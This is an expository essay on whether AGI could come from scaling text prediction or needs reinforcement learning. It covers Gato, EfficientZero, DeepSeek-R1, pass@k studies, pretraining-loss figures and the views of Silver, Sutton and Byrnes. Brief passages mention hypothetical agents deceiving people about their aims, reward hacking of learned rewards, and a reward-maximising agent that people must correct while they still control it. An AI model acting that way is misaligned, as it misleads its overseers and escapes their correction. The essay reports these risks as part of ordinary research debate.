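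Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that somebody in this scenario would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimates implied about 50%. A high figure is easier to reach with several routes, because five independent routes with a 37% chance each would give a 90% chance that at least one works. But the routes are not fully independent. One commenter pointed out that if the scaling laws broke down, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail and OmegaStar might too, while the others would be less affected.

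A reviewer on the forum where *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* appeared found the five examples unconvincing because they described "inputs, not outcomes". Kokotajlo said how much compute each project would use but hardly argued that anything transformative would result. The reviewer added that a smaller version of the search over bureaucracies could already be run with GPT-3, and asked why nobody had done it. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't had space to argue for each design and had hoped for objections to particular ones. *How would something like OmegaStar be transformative?* answers a similar question by saying that OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would plan, understand their strategic situation and be able to deceive people about their aims. It still doesn't explain why more compute would produce those abilities.

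### Reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, four RL researchers at DeepMind made the most ambitious case against relying on text (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody has to specify these abilities as separate goals, because any animal that does well in a complicated environment needs them.

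Silver and colleagues suggested that the choice of reward might hardly matter. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected could eventually need to understand the tides, persuade people to help it and found a company. They pointed to AlphaZero, which developed openings, tactics and endgame play from the single goal of winning. They went further and conjectured that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments would develop general intelligence in practice.

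"Reward Is Enough" cited GPT-3 as part of the "significant success" of language modelling, but argued that predicting text might not be enough. It pointed out that people use language to influence others, and often need to say things that no existing document contains, such as when trying to control a new disease. It also argued that prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions, and that a fixed dataset mostly helps with problems already solved in the data. For example, a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

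"Reward Is Enough" clearly rejects the narrow thesis but does not commit to the broad one. It allows that a good agent might use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms" and offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. Reward could therefore be enough for intelligence even if AGI required new ideas, and such an AGI would not be prosaic.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the main published objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that a single-number reward cannot adequately represent conflicting goals. Suppose a kitchen robot has three plans. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the cautious one 0 and 10, and the balanced one 4 and 4. If the weights for speed and safety add up to 1, the balanced plan's weighted total is always 4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced plan, although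 most owners would prefer it.

A designer could fix this example with a different single number, such as the lower of the two scores. But the owner's priorities may change, and an agent trained only on the combined number has little basis for adjusting. Vamplew and colleagues therefore preferred agents that receive several rewards and keep them separate. They also thought that an AGI maximising one number would be unacceptably dangerous even if the method worked, a worry similar to Christiano's about a company trained only for profit. They disagreed with Silver and colleagues about how to do RL, and did not propose text prediction as an alternative.

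*Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021) was harsher, calling the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objecting that it rested on assertion instead of specific evidence. The criticism has some merit, because almost any useful ability can be described afterwards as having served some reward. The squirrel example would therefore look the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. The conjecture about artificial agents is easier to test, but in 2021 the best evidence for it still came from games.

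### Yudkowsky and Christiano on EfficientZero

An exchange that November also concerned how much experience an RL agent needs. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had just presented EfficientZero, which learned each Atari game from two hours of play. Its median score across the games was 109% and its mean was 194%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. DQN had a median of 96% and a mean of 220%, but it had used 500 times as much data.

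EfficientZero modified MuZero, an agent that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search through possible futures. MuZero's model learned only from rewards and from estimates of good moves and positions. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which consists of at least a few hundred numbers. This fits LeCun's argument that prediction supplies far more information than reward. They also had the model predict the total reward over several steps, because it is easier to see that a Pong player who stands still will miss the ball than to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost. Finally, they used the model to correct estimates based on old games, which the agent had played with a weaker strategy.

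Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was debating with Christiano whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. He thought EfficientZero's results, if correct, contradicted Christiano's gradual picture at the frontier of "the most AGI-ish part" of the field. He considered MuZero the central contemporary model for approaching AGI, so a large jump there mattered more to him than one in a peripheral task. In another conversation in the same series, he granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for those who expected scaling to work, but he did not believe that a far larger GPT would match humans. His ideas for reaching AGI involved more than adding layers.

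Christiano denied that EfficientZero's result was a great surprise. MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little data, and a small academic group had held the previous record with a method that made richer predictions but did no search. He considered combining the two methods an obvious way to improve. He had seen an estimate that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much data as its predecessor, though he suspected the gain was larger. He roughly guessed that earlier yearly gains had been fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain would fit the pattern.

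Christiano also rejected the premise that Atari was close to AGI. He said that quickly learning to predict the next frame of a game had "tiny economic relevance" and that few people were working on it. He expected transformative AI to come from a field with even more investment than language modelling had in 2021, where large surprises would be rarer. Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on this assumption, and Christiano agreed that it did. He would have been surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial for robotics, and he was willing to bet that it wouldn't.

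Christiano replied by using language modelling as an example of a moderately competitive field, without claiming that AGI would be a language model. He judged research by the money and effort behind it instead of by its training signal. This left his 2016 definition as open as before, although his expectation that superhuman AI would need RL played no part in the argument. Later work on the benchmark looks more like gradual progress than a jump. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a median of 129% and a mean of 243%.

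### Gato, an agent trained like a language model

In May 2022 DeepMind presented a system with features of both RL agents and language models. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned its tasks by imitation, whereas OpenAI had hoped to use RL to train one agent for many tasks with Universe.

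The researchers turned all of Gato's data into sequences of tokens. They encoded words, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints as whole numbers, and split images into small patches. A transformer then learned to predict the next token with the cross-entropy loss used for GPT-3, except that only text and actions counted towards the loss. The user chose a task by giving Gato a recorded demonstration, much as a user of GPT-3 puts examples in the prompt.

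Gato was trained like a language model, but mostly on other kinds of data. About 85% of its training sequences came from games, robots and other control tasks, and less than 7% from plain text. Most of the control data came from specialist agents that had each learned one task by RL, and Gato was trained to imitate them with a single network.

Gato reached at least half of the specialists' scores on more than 450 of 604 tasks, and matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games matched or beat the average human on 44 of them. On the other seven, the agents it had learned from were also below human level. Christiano had expected imitation to be limited in this way, though the limit is not absolute. After some extra training on demonstrations of block stacking, Gato did slightly better than the agent that had provided them.

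Reed and colleagues also tested whether skills carried over to new tasks, as the plan for Universe had required. After further training on 500 human demonstrations of an unfamiliar stacking task, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. But on the Atari game Boxing, which they had kept out of Gato's original training data, a network with no earlier training seemed to learn better than Gato. Performance improved steadily with size across the three versions of Gato they compared, and they expected more data and larger networks to extend the range of tasks. Others continued to work on agents of this kind. *RoboCat* (2023) describes one that handled 141 variations of simulated and real robot tasks.

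### How general the narrowing was

By the middle of 2022, the narrow picture of prosaic AGI was far from universal. It appears most clearly in forum discussions that began with GPT-3, and even there Gwern and Irpan expected a successful system to need more than text. DeepMind's RL researchers did not share it at all. They had an obvious interest in defending RL because they had spent their careers on it, but they kept to their view, and Silver and Sutton argued for learning from experience again in 2025.

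Alignment researchers and forecasters held views in between. Hubinger and Kokotajlo each listed many possible routes, but both treated language modelling as a serious contender, and Hubinger argued that RL would have to match it on cost. These writers did not rely on the word "prosaic" to make their cases, so their work is better evidence of which routes people believed in than of how people used the term.

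Gato suggests that language-modelling methods spread faster than the belief that text alone would be enough for AGI. The Gato paper names GPT-3 as an inspiration. Gato used GPT-3's architecture and loss, but mainly to predict the actions of RL agents.

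## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning returns, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning (RL) played only a small part in training InstructGPT. It became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model. Developers train such language models further by RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI tested o1 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary language model.

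OpenAI explained little about how it had trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method and the weights of its reasoning models, so most of the public evidence comes from DeepSeek and researchers who followed it.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable reward than the learned one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one. A program can also run a model's code to check whether it passes a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek say in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they avoided a learned reward for such problems because they worried about reward hacking.

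They used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. A is called the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the size of A. The method limits the size of each update, as PPO does, but PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do. Here the group's average does that job.

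Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model writes four solutions. One gives 47, two give 53 because they don't subtract the overlap, and one gives 46 because of an addition error. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is about 0.433. The correct solution's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong solution's is about −0.58.

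The advantages depend on how many of the four solutions are right:

| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The method reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. It is rather crude, because it treats a whole solution as good or bad. The two solutions that gave 53 counted the multiples correctly, but training makes those correct steps less likely along with the mistake. Over many groups this effect averages out, since correct steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

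If all four solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 96% of groups of four contain no correct solution. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions at a time, which lowers the figure to 85%. A network with random weights would almost never solve an AIME problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. OpenAI's Universe agents had failed at web tasks for the same reason. Pretraining avoids this problem by producing a model that sometimes succeeds.

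### R1-Zero before and after RL

In its clearest experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a required format.

Before RL, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME on its first attempt. After RL, it solved 71.0% in the January 2025 preprint and 77.9% in the version that *Nature* published that September. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and it began to check its work and switch to better approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

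A simple case shows why reward favours longer solutions. Suppose a model must say whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Counting through the string step by step gives the right answer, while guessing is right half the time. If 5% of the solutions in the training text use counting, a model that imitates them counts 5% of the time and scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. RL rewards every counted answer but only half of the guesses, so the model gradually shifts to counting, which it could already do, and its accuracy approaches 100% without any new skill.

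The reward contained very little information. R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000 steps with 512 solutions each, so about 5.3 million solutions were marked right or wrong. That is at most about 670 kilobytes, close to the upper limit for the results of AlphaGo Zero's training games. AlphaGo Zero made up for this with search, which R1-Zero lacked, but R1-Zero had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before RL began.

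R1-Zero is a difficult case for the narrow thesis, which is about models trained *mainly* to predict text. By DeepSeek's figures, RL took about 101,000 processor-hours and pretraining about 2.66 million, so RL used about 4% of the total. R1-Zero is therefore mainly a text predictor when judged by compute, but about four-fifths of its AIME score came from RL. Either way, R1-Zero supports the broad thesis, because both stages use existing deep learning methods.

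DeepSeek also found that smaller models could acquire these gains by imitation. It trained them to predict the text of about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions from R1, a more polished relative of R1-Zero. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% when trained directly by RL. As with Gato, ordinary prediction was enough to train the smaller models because RL had already produced a good model for them to imitate.

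These results only partly test Christiano's 2016 claim that passing human level would need RL or new ideas. R1-Zero beat the average human competitor, but the best competitors solve every problem. The base model's 15.6% is also weak evidence about the limit of imitation, because the model learned from web text that mixes expert solutions with everything else. The distilled models show how much the choice of text to imitate can matter.

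### Does RL add abilities or reliability?

If R1-Zero could already solve the problems now and then, RL might only have made it more consistent. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models from before and after RL many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 on the AIME, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

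pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt (k = 1), but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them with enough attempts. In one comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, both versions solved 19, the base model solved four more, and the RL-trained version solved no others. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. The researchers tried six RL algorithms and found little difference between them.

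The lines can cross because RL makes a model favor approaches that already work. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time but no longer produces the approach that occasionally solved the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

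With 1,024 attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Someone who picked a random number from 0 to 999 each time would have a 64% chance of hitting a given AIME answer at least once. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they looked at 25 questions that the base model rarely got right and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also tried programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. On LiveCodeBench, RL raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 23.8% to 28.1%. After 128 attempts, the base model had solved about 50% and the trained model 42.8%.

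Wen, Liu and colleagues took the same objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, using another language model as the judge. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every number of attempts they tried. So on these problems, part of the base model's success when given many attempts came from right answers with bad reasoning. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the judge, which can make mistakes.

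Others suspected that the RL had been too short or too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. RL helped most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks that the starting model already handled well, RL again narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Larger developers now run RL for far longer than the early studies did. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improved log-linearly over many thousands of RL steps, meaning that each equal gain needed several times as much training as the one before.

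In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name, because it is hard to know what a model has already seen in its pretraining text. They then used RL to train it on problems that combined two operations. Afterwards it could solve some problems that combined three or more, which it had never practised. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this result.

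Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives almost every possible solution some probability, so strictly speaking RL never creates a solution from nothing. But suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. RL has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model can now prove something it couldn't before.

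If Yue and colleagues are right about large models too, prediction supplies most of the abilities and the narrow thesis looks stronger. The experiments with longer training and invented skills support only the broad thesis, because RL did something in them that prediction had not. All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that researchers have mostly studied RL separately from pretraining. The question therefore remains open for frontier models.

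Repeated sampling doesn't remove the need for a reward. Someone with 1,024 attempts and no answer key still has to find the right one, and the most common answer may be wrong. A checker that picks out the right answer supplies the same information as the reward in RL, but after training instead of during it. Christiano's claim seems safest in a slightly weaker form: a model needs some signal about what works to go well beyond the people it imitates, and RL is the most practical way to use that signal.

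### The training behind the mathematical proofs

AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that no person had, which is a stronger test of that claim than school contests are. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system whose training is the best documented. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. After pretraining on code and mathematical text, it trained with RL on about 80 million statements that another model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's method but starts from a language model, and it supports the broad thesis much more than the narrow one.

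The systems behind the results of 2026 are much less open. In May OpenAI used an unreleased model to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), in which each result solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. The largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. One paper settled whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, a question mathematicians had answered for whole numbers in 1970.

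OpenAI published a good deal about how it used the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that an average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. They add that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, with summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it had trained the model, and the share of RL in that training is not public.

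When an earlier OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, its researchers credited advances in general-purpose RL and in letting the model think for longer. It would be surprising if OpenAI had left RL out a year later. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has linked the mathematical breakthroughs to better pretraining. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that the groundbreaking results began with a model that had reached a certain level of skill at predicting text. The two explanations are compatible. Separating them would require giving the pretrained model the same problems and the same proof checker without any RL, and nobody has published that experiment.

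The proofs are strong evidence that AI can pass human level in parts of mathematics, and they fit the broad thesis. They also fit Christiano's expectation about RL, since no known system has reached this level by prediction alone. But as long as developers keep the training secret, the proofs can't show that RL was necessary or settle whether the narrow thesis is right.

### What pretraining loss shows

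Pachocki's remark came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. He argued that AI's many techniques are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Few leaders of AI companies have come closer to the idea behind the narrow thesis. To support his argument, Pachocki gave the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, a 2022 descendant of GPT-3, though companies rarely release such figures.

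OpenAI measured how well each model, before any RL, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code held out of the training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart is cross-entropy loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4, released in 2023, about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 0.37, 0.40 and 0.47 for the correct next token.

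Most of the improvement came late. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

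In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from RL.

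Loss doesn't measure this kind of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage at all. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Large-scale RL had greatly improved Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss, according to a summary in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). From 2023 to 2025, language models improved enormously while their skill at predicting text hardly improved, so the evidence for those years supports only the broad thesis.

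OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may have exaggerated the standstill. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures don't account for this change. If tokens became 10% longer, a model that predicted the same code equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token, such as 0.99 instead of 0.90. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 should be more reliable because both came after the change.

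Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast reasoning models with downloadable weights become more capable without better prediction, meaning that the loss of the base model stays the same. Their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. So about half of the recent progress of these models would have happened even if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

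The acceleration of 2026 gives the narrow thesis more support, because prediction itself is improving quickly again. But a forum user called gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of accumulated research and hardware took effect within a few months. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without any lasting change in pace. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

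Broad measures of capability showed no matching jump. In December, METR's researchers hypothesised that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, which base-model loss does not capture. Models with different losses could then do equally well on tests that let them write as much as they like. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already found that capabilities improved faster when reasoning models arrived, except on one test that allows five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools. RL training had not concentrated on that kind of task. If that explains the exception, the gains from RL depend heavily on which tasks developers choose to train on, which makes them weaker evidence for *general* intelligence.

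### Better algorithms and added compute

Scaling alone may not explain the faster fall in loss. Cotra and Denain noted that standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, and Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than added compute to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

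A rough calculation supports him. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so a model trained with 10^26 used about 320 times as much. Over six years, that is growth of about 2.6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year, so developers could reach the same performance with a sixth of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three lower estimates, which range from just under three to four times a year. Even these are a little above the growth in compute, although the comparison mixes models from different companies. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

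This finding doesn't clearly support either thesis. The improved systems are still language models first trained to predict text, so a supporter of the narrow thesis can count them as successes. But scaling leaves the method much the same, and here the method kept changing, so the finding gives less support to the expectation that the 2020 recipe would reach AGI just by getting bigger.

Further progress may no longer depend mainly on better pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system would be an AGI, or close to one, made by applying RL to a model pretrained on prediction.

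Whether such a system would be prosaic depends on its new algorithms, most of which the companies keep secret. If any of them is a deep new idea, the system would not be prosaic under Christiano's 2016 wording, but it might still be under his looser 2018 account.

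## The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over new methods and names

Reasoning models brought reinforcement learning (RL) back as a later stage in training language models. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, thought RL should be the main way AI systems learn. Others expected AGI to need a design that nobody had invented yet, and some thought AI systems would soon invent it. By the end of 2025, people were also arguing about what to call the systems companies were already building.

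### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that RL agents mastered many simulated tasks, such as Go and Dota 2, but never mastered real problems, which seldom have one exact reward. Language models then learned a much wider range of skills from human data, they write, and researchers largely gave up on agents that learn for themselves. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something, because AlphaZero had discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and they doubt that a system trained only to imitate could do the same.

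They also think developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. An agent can produce its own data by acting, and those data get better as the agent does. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this beyond mathematics. Their agents would keep learning for months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation, and would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, so an agent rewarded for the expert's opinion will never learn to make a good cake that the expert underrates. It could learn to if its reward came from people who had eaten the cake.

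Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to reasoning. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton face an obvious difficulty that Christiano raised in 2016 with his example of a company that maximises profit, since profit is on their list of possible rewards. They reply that users could steer the reward. If a user asked an agent to improve their fitness, a separate network might calculate a reward from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and change the mixture if the user was dissatisfied. In the same way, people could correct an agent that makes paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources.

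This works only if people notice the problem in time and still control the agent. OpenAI's summarization experiments had also shown how training can exploit a learned reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

They also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's later figures for pretraining loss support this for 2023 to 2025, but not for 2026.

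Silver and Sutton reject the narrow thesis, at least for superhuman systems, because they think imitation "in isolation" probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. They are less clear about human-level AGI, since they grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently. They are more confident about the broad thesis than they were in "Reward is Enough", which left room for undiscovered algorithms. They now believe "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" is a strong enough foundation. However, they expect new methods of exploration and long-term planning, so choosing the algorithms may involve a good deal of invention.

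Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, expects a larger break with current methods. In an online series that he began in 2022 and has revised several times, he asks how people could safely use an AGI that learns and thinks like the human brain. He believes the brain runs a form of model-based RL that AI researchers have not yet invented. A model-based agent, such as MuZero, learns to predict the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to plan.

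In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the cortex starts from scratch and does most of the learning. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks even a desire for justice comes directly or indirectly from this reward. Programmers who built a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one that would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

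In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes explains why he doesn't consider today's language models AGI. One of his tests is to found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He thinks models fall far short of this because somebody has to keep assigning them tasks and putting the project back on track. He attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation, which he thinks can't take them far beyond what people have already worked out. Humans invented language and science from nothing, but he doubts that billions of language models could do so in thousands of years, since they need language in their training data.

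The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against part of this. But the models worked in fields that people had created and that had an exact standard of proof, so the proofs don't show that a model could create such a field or run a company.

Byrnes makes a more specific argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, which also explains why he thinks an AGI must keep learning after its release. Suppose a model with fixed weights has to imitate a student by predicting what they would write after a year of studying an unfamiliar subject. The model has to work out what the student would have learned. To do this properly, it would have to run a learning algorithm, and Byrnes argues that a network can't acquire one just by imitating people who learn.

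One critic replied that small changes might be enough, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning. When another reader proposed something similar, Byrnes answered that such a system might or might not be possible, but its learning would come from the program that kept retraining it rather than from imitation. Somebody also asked him why he wrote as though language models learned only by imitation, when developers also train them with reinforcement learning. He admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between different claims.

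A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested a more mundane reason why models don't learn after release. Their weights change throughout RL, but companies then freeze them. A new model comes out every couple of months, so there is little point in paying for the old one to keep learning.

Byrnes has also had trouble saying exactly what current methods lack. An earlier version of his introduction sorted the ingredients of brain-like AGI into groups: those found in all popular machine learning algorithms, such as a way of learning; those found in only some, such as RL and explicit planning; and those "mostly or totally absent". His example of the last group was the ability to form a thought like "I'm going to the store", which combines immediate actions, predictions and a flexible plan within a model of the world.

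A reader suggested that an agent built on a language model might already do this when it writes out a plan step by step. Byrnes thanked the reader and deleted the whole passage. He still believed something like it was true, but said it would take work to state precisely and wasn't very relevant to the post. In the new version, he says that some of his assumptions also apply to existing algorithms, but that nobody has invented the whole architecture, with all its parts and connections.

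He had first said that some of the parts were missing, but he now said that what was missing was their combination. The new claim is easier to defend, since no single feature of a language model can refute it. But it also brings his design closer to prosaic AGI, because the broad thesis allows any combination of existing methods. Christiano himself had imagined combining a neural network with memory and attention.

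In both versions, Byrnes calls brain-like AGI "a specific thing that might or might not happen", independently of prosaic AGI. He clearly denies the narrow thesis. He also has doubts about the broad one, because he doesn't believe further training can turn a language model into a real continual learner. But he hasn't argued that every other combination of existing methods would fail.

Byrnes's separation of the two kinds of AGI fits the wording of Christiano's 2016 essay better than the looser 2018 account. A brain-like AGI would learn from a score that its programmers specify, so an alignment researcher could treat it as the same kind of black box. It would resemble the RL agents Christiano worried about in 2016 more closely than a chatbot does. Byrnes also warns that we learn little about how to align RL agents from getting language models to follow instructions sensibly, because he considers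 RL agents a "profoundly different" class of algorithm.

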